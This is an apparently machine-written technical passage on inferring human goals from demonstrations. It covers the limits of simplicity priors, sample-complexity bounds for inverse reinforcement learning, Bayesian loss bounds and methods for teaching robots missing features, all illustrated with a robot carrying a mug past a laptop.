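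Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to determine what the person wants. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The table gives five explanations for why a user steers around the laptop.

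| The user's goal | How the user acts on goals | What an agent with this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mug away from the laptop | Fairly well, with human biases | Steer around the laptop |
| None, as all outcomes are equal | Makes the same movements whatever the goal | Anything |
| Make exactly these movements | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the user, mistakes included |
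| Avoid making these movements | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything the user wouldn't do |
| Bring the mug over the laptop | As badly as the first user acts well | Carry coffee over the laptop |

All five predict the same behaviour in every situation, so neither more demonstrations nor new layouts can distinguish them. This is worse than the ambiguity in the previous section, because observing the person in different environments could reduce that ambiguity.

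Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. The middle three explanations are barely longer than that minimum, because each adds only a few lines to a description of what the user does.

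The sensible explanation in the first row needs a longer program because it also has to specify the user's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the program would have to include the size of each effect. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three useless explanations. It also can't distinguish the first row from the last, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

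The results about the useless explanations hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a fair condition. But the claim that the sensible explanation is substantially longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the variety of human biases and to evidence that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about what counts as rational.

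### What weaker assumptions can achieve

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer a person's goals. People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Even a crude assumption, such as that people rarely do the opposite of what they want, eliminates the last row of the table. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the person's biases from data and met significant practical difficulties.

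Inferring goals is easier when the task is narrow. Christiano accepts that it can work where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Driving from one place to another meets these conditions, but designing a city or running a company probably doesn't. Carrying a mug across a table is much more like driving. The agent also doesn't need to outdo the user, because a path as good as the user's own will keep the laptop dry.

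Other kinds of evidence can also help. Skalse and Abate suggest combining IRL with other data, and a commenter on Wehner's post expects preference comparisons to work better than IRL. A comparison doesn't require the user to steer the arm well, which removes one source of mistakes. But an answer is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires assumptions. A user who believes in the waterproof cover will say they don't mind the path over the laptop. Christiano's table already includes the person's answers to every possible question, so asking more questions doesn't solve that version of the problem.

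Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make a very weak assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Someone specifies an upper bound on each demonstrator's policy loss, and the learner keeps every reward under which the demonstrator stays within that bound. When several demonstrators share a goal, the learner keeps only the rewards that meet this condition for all of them.

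Suppose two users both want to avoid the laptop, and the person sits on the left. One user goes left 80% of the time, the other goes right 80% of the time, and both go over the laptop the remaining 20%. A goal gives 1 point to each path that serves it and 0 to the others, and the declared bound on each user's average loss is 0.3. "Avoid the laptop" passes because both users lose 0.2 points on average. "Stay near the person" fails because the second user never goes left and so loses a full point. "Take the short path", which runs over the laptop, fails because both users lose 0.8. Only the correct goal passes, even though neither user acted optimally and the learner had no model of when or why they slip.

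Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of surviving rewards. Kim and colleagues also prove that demonstrators can jointly reveal which rewards make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. This requires the demonstrators to cover enough different situations and their declared bounds to be nearly exact.

In one experiment, each simulated demonstrator crossed a 20-by-20 grid knowing how to use only one of its 20 portals. Kim and colleagues measured how far the ideal behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most portals.

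A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools and made wrong calls to the others. With demonstrations from all five, the learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32% across one to five demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

The method depends heavily on the declared bounds. In the mug example, a bound of 0.1 would eliminate all three goals, including the true one, and a bound of 1 would eliminate none. When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. That requires a way to recognise good performance, which the imperfect demonstrations can't provide on their own.

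## How many demonstrations are enough

The number of demonstrations a learner needs depends on what it has to achieve. To carry a mug as well as the user does, a robot only needs to know what the user's paths are like on average. Listing every goal the user might have takes far more data, because the list depends on what the user would do in every state, including states that never appeared in the demonstrations. A robot that has already planned a route may only need to know how much worse that route could be than the best one, and a single demonstration is sometimes enough for that.

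### Matching the user's performance

In Abbeel and Ng's method, the learner adds up each feature's values along a path, multiplying each value by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay, then averages these totals over the paths a policy produces. These k averages, one per feature, are called the policy's *feature expectations* and written μ. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected total reward is w · μ, the same weighted sum of the feature expectations.

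The learner doesn't know the weights w, but it doesn't need to, because a policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the user earns nearly the same reward under any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For example, if the robot's paths keep the mug as far from the laptop and as close to the person, on average, as the user's paths do, the robot does as well as the user, whether the user cares about the laptop, the person or both.

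To find such a policy, the learner starts with an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the user beats it by the widest margin. It plans the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection, and looks for weights under which the user beats everything in the collection. It stops when no weights give the user an advantage of more than ε. Before starting the task, the robot picks one policy from the collection at random, with probabilities that bring the averages as close as possible to the user's. For example, if the user goes left half the time and right the other half, choosing "always left" or "always right" with equal probability gives the correct averages. The repeated planning takes computation but none of the user's time, because demonstrations are needed only to estimate the user's averages.

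The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the average feature totals follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so multiplying the total by (1−γ) rescales it to between 0 and 1. For any one feature, the chance that the rescaled average over m independent demonstrations is off by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−2τ²m). The chance that at least one of k features is off by that much is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²m).

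Abbeel and Ng measure the gap between two lists of averages as an ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If each of the k averages is off by at most ε/(2√k), the distance is at most ε/2. The other half of ε covers the gap that remains when the search for a policy stops. Setting τ to ε(1−γ)/(2√k) and allowing a total failure probability of δ gives

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

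where log is the natural logarithm. The quantity ε(1−γ) is the permitted loss as a share of the largest loss possible. For a loss of at most a tenth of that maximum, with 95% confidence, ε(1−γ) is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The five features of the mug task then require 1,000 × log 200, or about 5,300 demonstrations. Fifty features require about 76,000. At 48 seconds each, the fastest rate in the first section, 5,300 demonstrations would take 71 hours.

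Halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, to about 21,000. Keeping the original permitted loss but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number only to about 6,900.

In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had 15 features, for which the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations at the same settings, or 640 hours of two-minute drives. They used one drive per style. The formula gives such a high number partly because it treats a whole recording as a single sample, although two minutes of driving contained 1,200 recorded moments. It also allows for features that vary as widely as possible from one recording to the next. If a user carries the mug along almost the same path every time in the same layout, very few demonstrations are needed to estimate the averages for that layout.

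### States, features and the size of the bound

The formula contains the number of features but not the number of states. The learner estimates only k averages, rather than what the user would do in each state, and averaging over a thousand states takes no more samples than averaging over ten. A larger environment does make planning harder, but the learner doesn't need demonstrations to find out how the environment responds to its actions, because Abbeel and Ng assume it already knows.

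The number of states matters again when the features describe individual states. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every combination of state and action could represent any reward. On their grid of 128 by 128 cells, even one feature per cell would mean 16,384 features, for which the formula gives about 44 million demonstrations at the settings above. They used 64 regions as features instead, which lowers the formula's result to about 100,000, and in the experiment a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. However, a short list of features may have no weighted sum that reproduces the true reward, and this mismatch adds loss that more demonstrations don't reduce.

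Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found a bound that grows much more slowly with the number of features. They measure error by the single worst feature. Since the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, an error of at most 0.1 in every average can change the weighted sum by at most 0.1, however many features there are. The learner no longer has to estimate each average more precisely as the list gets longer, so k remains only inside the logarithm. If planning is exact and the recordings are long enough, their bound is

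m ≥ 18/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The constant is larger, so this bound is lower only when there are more than nine features.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,300 | 9,500 |
| 15 | 19,200 | 11,500 |
| 50 | 76,000 | 13,700 |

Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If so, the steep growth with k came from how the original proof measured error, and adding features requires fewer extra demonstrations than it first appeared.

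Syed and Schapire also noticed that an agent that matches the user's averages can do neither much worse nor much better than the user. Their own algorithm can do better than the user if it is told in advance which features are good and which are bad. Suppose the robot is told that closeness to the laptop is never good and closeness to the person is never bad, and the user's hand dips towards the laptop. A path without the dip that is equally close to the person is at least as good, whatever the exact weights are. Given this information, the algorithm can even run without demonstrations, by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights. In the mug task, however, some users want the mug near the laptop and others want it far away. The algorithm can allow for both by including each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, but then it is guaranteed only to match the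 user.

The error in these bounds falls slowly, in proportion to 1/√m. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a faster rate for a version of maximum causal entropy IRL with weighted-sum rewards. They use KL divergence, a standard measure, to compare the learner's distribution of whole paths with the expert's. The divergence falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so halving it takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. If no reward in the learner's class reproduces the expert's behaviour, this rate applies only to the divergence in excess of the best available reward's, and more demonstrations don't remove the rest.

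The improvement matters less for policy loss, because in general a divergence of D still allows a difference in average reward proportional to √D, which brings back the slower rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that gives behaviour cloning a 1/n rate on a similar measure. The rate alone is therefore not a reason to infer a reward rather than copy actions. The reason has to be that there are fewer things to estimate, such as five weights instead of an action for every situation, or that the reward will be used somewhere new.

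For a new environment, the bound from Villin and colleagues in the previous section applies instead of the numbers above. How fast that bound improves doesn't depend on how many practice environments are available.

### Recovering every compatible reward

A learner could try to find every reward function that would make the user's behaviour optimal, instead of matching the user. Researchers call these functions the *feasible reward set*. The learner then doesn't have to choose among reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well, and someone can decide later which to use.

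Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much data this takes. In their definition, the learner succeeds if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε for any state, action and time step, and the same holds in the other direction. They prove that for some problems any successful method needs, on average, at least a constant times

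H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

queries. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in the task. If the effects of actions don't change from step to step, H² replaces H³. When there are many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the requirement. A simple method that queries every combination equally often needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound is close to the true difficulty of the problem.

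These queries are very different from demonstrations, because nobody performs the task from start to finish. The learner names any state, action and time step, and a simulator returns a possible next state and the expert's action in the named state. The main result assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all the queries it counts go towards learning what the actions do. A robot with an accurate model of its own arm and table wouldn't need them, and the formula doesn't give the number of times a person has to carry a mug.

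The learner also needs queries to learn the expert's policy. Metelli and colleagues note that one query per state and time step is enough if the expert always takes the same action there. If the expert's actions vary, the learner needs more. A perfect expert takes an action only if it is as good as any other, so missing even a rare one makes the estimated set wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing an action that the expert takes 1% of the time, the learner needs about 300 queries in that state. If there is no lower limit on how rarely the expert can take an optimal action, no finite number of queries is enough.

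One query per state is manageable on a 9-by-9 grid, which has 81 states. But the mug task describes each state with 19 numbers, and if each could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁹ combinations. Features solved this problem for Abbeel and Ng, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) show in *Reward Compatibility* that learning the feasible set takes at least as many queries to the expert as there are states, even if the rewards and the effects of actions are weighted sums of known features. A reward is either in the set or not, so one unexpected action in one state can be enough to exclude it.

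They suggest instead grading each reward by how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best achievable score under it. In the earlier scene with three paths, a user who goes left gets the best score if the goal is to avoid the laptop, and one point less than the best if the goal is to take the short path. A small error in estimating the user's behaviour changes the grade slightly instead of removing a reward from the list. To grade a weighted-sum reward, the learner again needs only the user's feature expectations and the best achievable score. Grading doesn't produce the complete list, but most uses don't require one.

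Finding one reward that explains the expert is also easier than finding all of them. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a number of samples that is enough for this task, where the samples are again used to estimate what the actions do. This number grows with the square of the number of states. It also depends on a margin, which measures how clearly the expert's actions can beat the alternatives under some reward. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. If the margin is zero, no finite number is enough, because the slightest error in the estimated effects can make another action look better.

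Metelli and colleagues describe a later lower bound by the same researchers, from 2021, that does count trajectories. With two actions and recordings that start in every state equally often, the number of trajectories needed to identify a reward from a finite set grows at least as fast as S log S, where S is the number of states. So the number of states matters for identifying the reward, though not for matching the expert's performance.

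Much of this theory assumes an expert who never makes mistakes. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that seeing such an expert once in each state is enough to determine the optimal policy. One observation per state is not enough with a softmax user. In the earlier mug calculation, a user who wanted the mug near the person had a 21% chance of demonstrating one of the two inferior paths, which a robot relying on that single demonstration would mistake for the best one.

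### Bounding the loss of one policy

Before carrying coffee, a robot only needs to check whether its planned route is good enough, which doesn't require a complete list of goals. Brown and Niekum's method, introduced in the second section, can put an upper limit on the loss of any policy, including one that a programmer wrote by hand.

1. The learner draws rewards from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the absolute values of the weights adding up to 1. In the grid experiments, it took 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth reward after that, which leaves about 495.
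2. For each sampled reward, it works out the best policy and calculates how much worse the planned policy does. This gives 495 possible losses.
3. It sorts the losses from smallest to largest.
4. It chooses how much risk to ignore. At a level of 95%, it looks for the loss that 95% of the posterior stays at or below, which finance calls the *value at risk*.
5. It moves slightly further up the list, because 495 samples give only an estimate of that point. For 95% confidence, it reports the 478th loss instead of the 471st.

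In the mug example, the posterior gave 0.34 to avoiding the laptop, 0.58 to staying near the person and 0.08 to the short path. When the person is behind the laptop, the route over the laptop loses 1 point if the user wants to avoid the laptop and nothing otherwise, so its 95% value at risk is 1. The detour loses at most 0.2, so its value at risk is 0.2. Lowering the level to 60% would reduce the value at risk of the route over the laptop to 0, because that route loses nothing under 66% of the posterior.

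Brown and Niekum tested the method on random grids like those in the previous section, but with perfect demonstrations, each a 100-step path. They evaluated the policy produced by Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. For comparison, they rearranged Syed and Schapire's formula to give a limit on the loss for a fixed number of demonstrations.

| Upper limit on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of grids where the limit held |
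|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.94 that the new one reached with a single demonstration. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, no policy can lose more than 10, so limits of 142.6, 63.8 and 47.5 give no information at all. The older bound would fall below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations. (The formula in Brown and Niekum's appendix gives about 102 for one demonstration with eight features, not 142.6, but that is equally uninformative.)

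One reason for the enormous gap is that the new method gets much more information from each demonstration, which consists of 100 decisions by a perfect expert. The older bound uses only the feature totals of a path. The Bayesian learner also considers the alternatives at each step, so every decision is evidence that the expert's chosen direction was at least as good as the other three.

The other reason is that the new bound guarantees less. The older one holds for every reward that the features can express, including very unlikely ones, and needs no model of how the user chooses. Value at risk ignores the worst 5% or 1% of the posterior and depends on the posterior being accurate. The experiment suited the new bound because the demonstrator was perfect, the learner assumed nearly perfect choices, and the true weights came from a random draw that resembled the learner's uniform prior. The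 result shows that very few demonstrations can be enough when the assumptions are right, but not that 23,145 of the older bound's demonstrations are unnecessary when the assumptions are wrong.

Under those conditions, the method worked well. Brown and Niekum gave the policy under evaluation a wrong action in as many as 64 of the 81 cells. The limits still held at least 95% of the time after nine demonstrations, but only the 99% limits were reliable after one. A later test in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had a similar result on a 5-by-5 grid with four features, where the limits were high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six.

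### Choosing a policy after one demonstration

The table gives the limits from the driving test described earlier, averaged over 20 runs.

| Driver | Collisions | 95% value at risk | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case limit compares feature totals and puts all the weight on the feature whose total differs most from the demonstration's. A car is always in some lane but rarely in a collision, so differences in lane use dominated the comparison. The Bayesian learner inferred from the demonstrator's decisions that collisions were worth avoiding.

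The ranking is more convincing than the numbers behind it. A driver with nearly 14 collisions received a limit only slightly higher than a driver with none. Someone could use these limits to choose correctly among the three, but would get little warning when deciding whether a loss of 1.09 is acceptable, because the weight on collisions is still too uncertain after one demonstration.

The method can also improve a policy. In the earlier grid of white and red cells, where the penalty for entering red cells is uncertain, Brown and Niekum start with the best policy for the most likely reward. They try changing the action in each cell, keep the change that lowers the 99% value at risk most, and repeat until no single change helps. The resulting policy avoids the red cells, even from a starting point the demonstration didn't cover.

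An example with invented penalties shows why caution helps. Suppose one route crosses three white cells and one red cell, another crosses eight white cells, and each white cell has a penalty of 1. If red's penalty is 2, the short route totals 5 and the detour totals 8, so the detour is worse by 3. If red's penalty is 20, the short route totals 23 and is worse by 15. Unless the learner can nearly rule out a high penalty for red, the detour has the lower value at risk. The robot can therefore act sensibly without the demonstrations needed to learn red's exact penalty, although it will sometimes take a longer route unnecessarily.

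### What the tighter bound assumes

The posterior depends on a model of the user, so errors in that model carry over to the bound. In the previous section's noisy-demonstration test, setting β too high made the bounds too low. Repeated demonstrations can also make them too low. After the ten identical demonstrations in the mug example, the probability of "avoid the laptop" would be below 1%, so even the 99% value at risk of carrying coffee over the laptop would be zero, although the user may have gone left only out of habit.

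Brown and Niekum encountered a version of this problem when some pairs of states and actions appeared much more often than others, so they removed the duplicates. In the mug example, removing them would count the ten left turns as one and keep the odds at 1.7 to 1. But it also discards information about how often a fallible user makes each choice.

The learner also has to know its environment or be able to practise in a simulation of it. To calculate a possible loss, it has to find the best policy for each sampled reward and predict how well the planned policy would do. If the real arm sags under a full mug and the model doesn't include this, the losses are calculated for paths that the arm won't follow. The extra margin in the last step of the method covers only the randomness of drawing 495 rewards, so it doesn't account for this error, and drawing more rewards from the same posterior wouldn't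 correct it.

Finally, every sampled reward is a weighted sum of the features the learner started with. If none of those features involves the laptop, a route over the laptop and a route around it can score the same under all 495 rewards. The calculated loss can then fall to nearly zero with more demonstrations, while the true loss stays as high as it was after the first demonstration.

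## How the choice of features changes what can be learned

Whoever writes the list of features decides which goals a robot can infer. If the list leaves out the laptop, the robot can't learn that the user wants to protect it, but a longer list can require more demonstrations. A programmer can also skip the list and let the robot score raw states, such as the 19 numbers in the mug task. The robot can then represent the user's goal, but also an enormous number of wrong goals that fit the same demonstrations.

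### Ten demonstrations and three learners

In the scene with three paths, the laptop is in the middle of the table and the person sits on the left. Suppose a user who only wants to protect the laptop gives ten demonstrations, five to the left and five to the right. The table shows what three learners infer from these demonstrations, with β at 2 as before.

| What the learner works with | What it infers | What it does when the laptop moves next to the person |
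|---|---|---|
| Laptop, person and path length | "Avoid the laptop", by 120 to 1 over "stay near the person" | Keeps clear of the laptop |
| Person and path length | "Stay near the person", by 22,000 to 1 over "take the short path" | Carries coffee over the laptop |
| Raw positions | "Avoid the laptop", "keep out of the middle of the table" and many other goals that fit equally well | Depends on which goal it happened to pick |

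Each demonstration to the left makes the second learner more certain, because it multiplies the odds by 7.4. Demonstrations to the right don't correct the learner, because they are equally unlikely under both goals it considers.

The third learner can represent the right goal but can't single it out. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem with a similar cup and laptop. In the table, nobody has moved the laptop, so avoiding it looks the same as avoiding the middle of the tabletop. Moving the laptop would separate those two goals, but other coincidences would remain, such as how far the arm's elbow was bent. The user has more of these coincidences to break up when more numbers describe a state.

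### The cost of extra and missing features

An obvious precaution is to include every feature anyone can think of. Abbeel and Ng tested the downside of this in their grid experiment. Each of the 64 features marked one region, and only about one region in ten carried a reward. They ran their learner once with all 64 features and once with only the features for the rewarded regions, without giving it the sizes of the rewards.

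Averaged over 20 runs, the learner with the shorter list needed fewer demonstrations. The sample-size formula also gives a lower number for a shorter list, with 6,600 demonstrations for six features and about 100,000 for 64. Even the learner with all 64 features approached the expert's performance, so the extra features only slowed learning. The regions don't overlap, so they are fairly easy to tell apart, but features of a mug's path are often correlated. For example, a mug that moves closer to a person may also move closer to their face.

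A missing feature does more lasting damage. Abbeel and Ng considered a true reward that the features express only in part:

R(s) = w · φ(s) + u(s)

Here u(s) is the part that the weighted sum leaves out. They state that the learned policy can then do worse than the expert by an amount proportional to the largest absolute value of u(s).

Suppose the laptop isn't on the list of features and each step over it lowers the user's reward by 0.05 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted steps add up to at most 10, so a robot that matches the user on every listed feature loses at most 0.5 points by ignoring the laptop. If each step lowers the reward by 0.5 points, the robot can lose 5. Abbeel and Ng describe this as graceful degradation, which is fair when the missing feature matters little, but avoiding the laptop may be most of what someone carrying coffee past it cares about.

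### Noticing that a feature is missing

The learner without the laptop feature assigned a very high probability to the goal of having the mug near the person, but that goal fits the demonstrations badly. A user with that goal would go right about one time in nine, and this user went right half the time. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the poor fit because it only compares the listed goals with each other.

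*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot also judge how well any of its goals explains the person's behavior. One way to do this is to estimate β together with the goal, instead of fixing it in advance. In the example, "stay near the person" fits best at a β of only 0.69, where it explains the ten demonstrations just 1.8 times as well as random choice does. With the laptop on the list, "avoid the laptop" explains them 30 times as well as random choice does at a β of 2.

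The robot can run a similar check when the user pushes the arm to correct it. It looks at how the push changed the listed features, and calculates the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Its confidence is proportional to

1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where ‖a‖ is the strength of the user's push and ‖a*‖ is the strength of the gentlest one. Suppose the robot only knows about height above the table. The user pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, with a strength of 10, and the arm sinks slightly on the way. A downward push of strength 2 would have lowered it just as much. The difference is 100 − 4 = 96, so confidence is low, and the user was probably trying to change something the robot doesn't know about. If the user had pushed downwards with a strength of 2.5, the difference would be 2.25 and the confidence about 43 times higher.

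Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask for a new feature when its confidence drops below 0.1, a threshold they didn't tune extensively. Low confidence may mean that a feature is missing or that the user is clumsy, because in both cases no goal explains the behaviour well. High confidence can also mislead. If all ten demonstrations had gone left, "stay near the person" would have fitted them well, and the robot's confidence would have been high even though it had no feature for the laptop.

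Even when a feature is on the list, the demonstrations may contain too little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* detects this from how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the mug's distance from the laptop is nearly constant while its tilt differs every time, the user has probably controlled the distance and neglected the tilt. But they may not care about the tilt, so the robot describes in words what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address it. This recovered the reward significantly better than asking for demonstrations at random.

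### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Earlier robots that noticed a missing feature could only stop or ignore the user's correction. Bobu and colleagues developed *feature expansive reward learning* (FERL), which lets the user teach the robot the missing feature.

To do this, the user records *feature traces*. For closeness to the laptop, they start with the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guide it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. They don't have to give closeness a numerical value, because the method only assumes that the feature doesn't increase along each trace.

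Every pair of states in a trace is a training example, since the earlier state should have the higher value. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the reward experiments, gives 465 pairs. A small neural network φ learns to predict the order:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

If the network were trained only on the order of states within each trace, its values could run from 10 down to 5 in one trace and from 3 down to 0 in another. A second part of the training therefore pushes the network to give all starting states one value and all end states another. If a trace has to start with the feature at half its maximum strength, the user can specify that.

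The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. That push now changes a feature on the list, so the robot adjusts that feature's weight and plans a new path. Users can also start with an empty list, teach the features one at a time, and then give a few demonstrations, from which maximum entropy IRL estimates the weights.

Bobu and colleagues first tested whether the networks learned the intended features. They compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace, and divided the average squared error by that of an untrained network. Four traces were enough to learn distance from the table and distance from the laptop well. A feature that penalised passing above or between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its rough shape.

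Coincidences in the raw numbers caused problems even when the robot was learning a single feature. The fullest description of the arm and objects has 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often relied on irrelevant ones. Bobu and colleagues cut the description to 36 numbers. Mixing positions with orientations still caused problems, so they trained each feature on either the 27 position numbers or the 9 orientation numbers. This meant someone had to know whether a feature was about position or orientation. An automatic rule for deciding this was right about 85% of the time.

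### How much human input feature teaching saves

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep maximum entropy IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward from raw states and demonstrations. In one set of tests, the true reward depended on one, two or three features, and both methods started with no features. An expert recorded 20, 40 and 60 demonstrations for the three tasks, and deep IRL learned from up to half of them.

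| Features in the true reward | Input to deep IRL | Input to FERL | Approximate recorded states, deep IRL / FERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 demonstrations | 10 traces and 1 demonstration | 640 / 370 |
| 2 | 20 demonstrations | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations | 1,280 / 750 |
| 3 | 30 demonstrations | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations | 1,920 / 1,120 |

FERL reduced the number of full demonstrations by 90%, but the user still made slightly more recordings in total. The recordings were shorter, and a trace visits states that a good demonstration avoids, such as those directly above the laptop.

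The researchers judged the results in three ways. They rescaled the learned and true rewards to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average squared difference between them over the 10,000 test positions. They used each learned reward to plan paths between 100 pairs of start and end points, then scored those paths with the true reward. They also calculated how probable the truly best paths were under each learned reward.

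By the first measure, FERL came closer than deep IRL to the true reward across the three tasks. Deep IRL eventually learned the one-feature reward, which depended only on distance from the table, and its planned paths were as good as FERL's. With two or three features, deep IRL learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but traded them off poorly. FERL did better on all three measures in these cases.

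FERL's advantage was clearer when the robot already knew two features and was missing one. In this test, FERL used up to ten traces and the user's corrections, while deep IRL had up to ten demonstrations and access to the two known features. FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, but deep IRL's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received.

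All of these traces came from people who knew how the algorithm worked. In a user study, 12 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. The features learned from their traces were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. When only one feature was missing, rewards built with the participants' features beat deep IRL. When the robot had to build the whole reward from those features, FERL had no reliable advantage over deep IRL. Deep IRL had the benefit of an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, but the result also suggests that errors in several features add up.

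The participants taught only features that the researchers had described to them. A user at home would first have to work out what was bothering them, and a feature like comfort might be too abstract to teach by moving an arm.

The robot can reuse a learned feature for other preferences. A user who later wants the mug near the laptop could reverse the feature's weight without recording any new traces. Sharing features between people is less certain to work. Bobu (2023) points out in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that people differ in what they mean by "close", so one user's traces may stop at a distance that makes another user nervous.

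### Asking which behaviours are alike

Feature traces require a user who can name each feature and show it separately. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead shows people three paths and asks which two are most alike. Suppose one path goes left of the laptop, one goes right and one passes over it. Someone thinking about spills will pair the left and right paths, even though the two movements have little in common.

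A neural network turns each path into a short list of numbers, and training moves similar paths closer together. If A and B are the similar pair and C is the odd one out, the training error is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. Suppose α is 1, the network puts A and B at a distance of 4, and C is at a distance of 1 from both. Each term is then 4. Once A and B are 0.2 apart and C is 3 away from both, the error is zero. The robot then learns each user's reward on top of these lists, which now serve as its features.

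The answers show what matters to people, but not whether they want more or less of it. A user who wants the mug near the laptop and one who wants it far away can therefore answer the same questions and help train the same network.

Learning features this way takes many answers. In simulations with a robot arm, each path consisted of 2,037 numbers, and the simulated user cared about four features. After 100 questions, the learned features were no better than a random network's. After 1,000, they led to more accurate rewards than the alternatives, which included training the network on preference comparisons. A random network often did better than one trained on those comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the network trained on comparisons learned features that only happened to correlate with the preferences, which is worse than starting with no bias.

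In another test of the method, ten people answered 100 questions each. The resulting features predicted the true ones twice as well as a random network's, and also helped with the preferences of a person whose answers the network hadn't seen. The learned rewards improved much less than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when two features changed at once, and some judged the paths differently depending on the viewing angle. A single user probably wouldn't answer 1,000 questions for one mug, so the method makes most sense when many people share the work before a robot reaches its users.

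### Preferring rewards with few features

A learner can also narrow down what a person might want without asking anyone, by assuming that people care about only a few things. In the mug task, 90 of the 242 possible preferences favour the path the user first showed. Only three of those involve a single feature: avoiding the laptop, staying near the person and staying near the person's face. Assuming that only one feature matters would remove the other 87. It wouldn't help the learner choose between the laptop and the person, and it would rule out the user's actual preference if the user cared about both.

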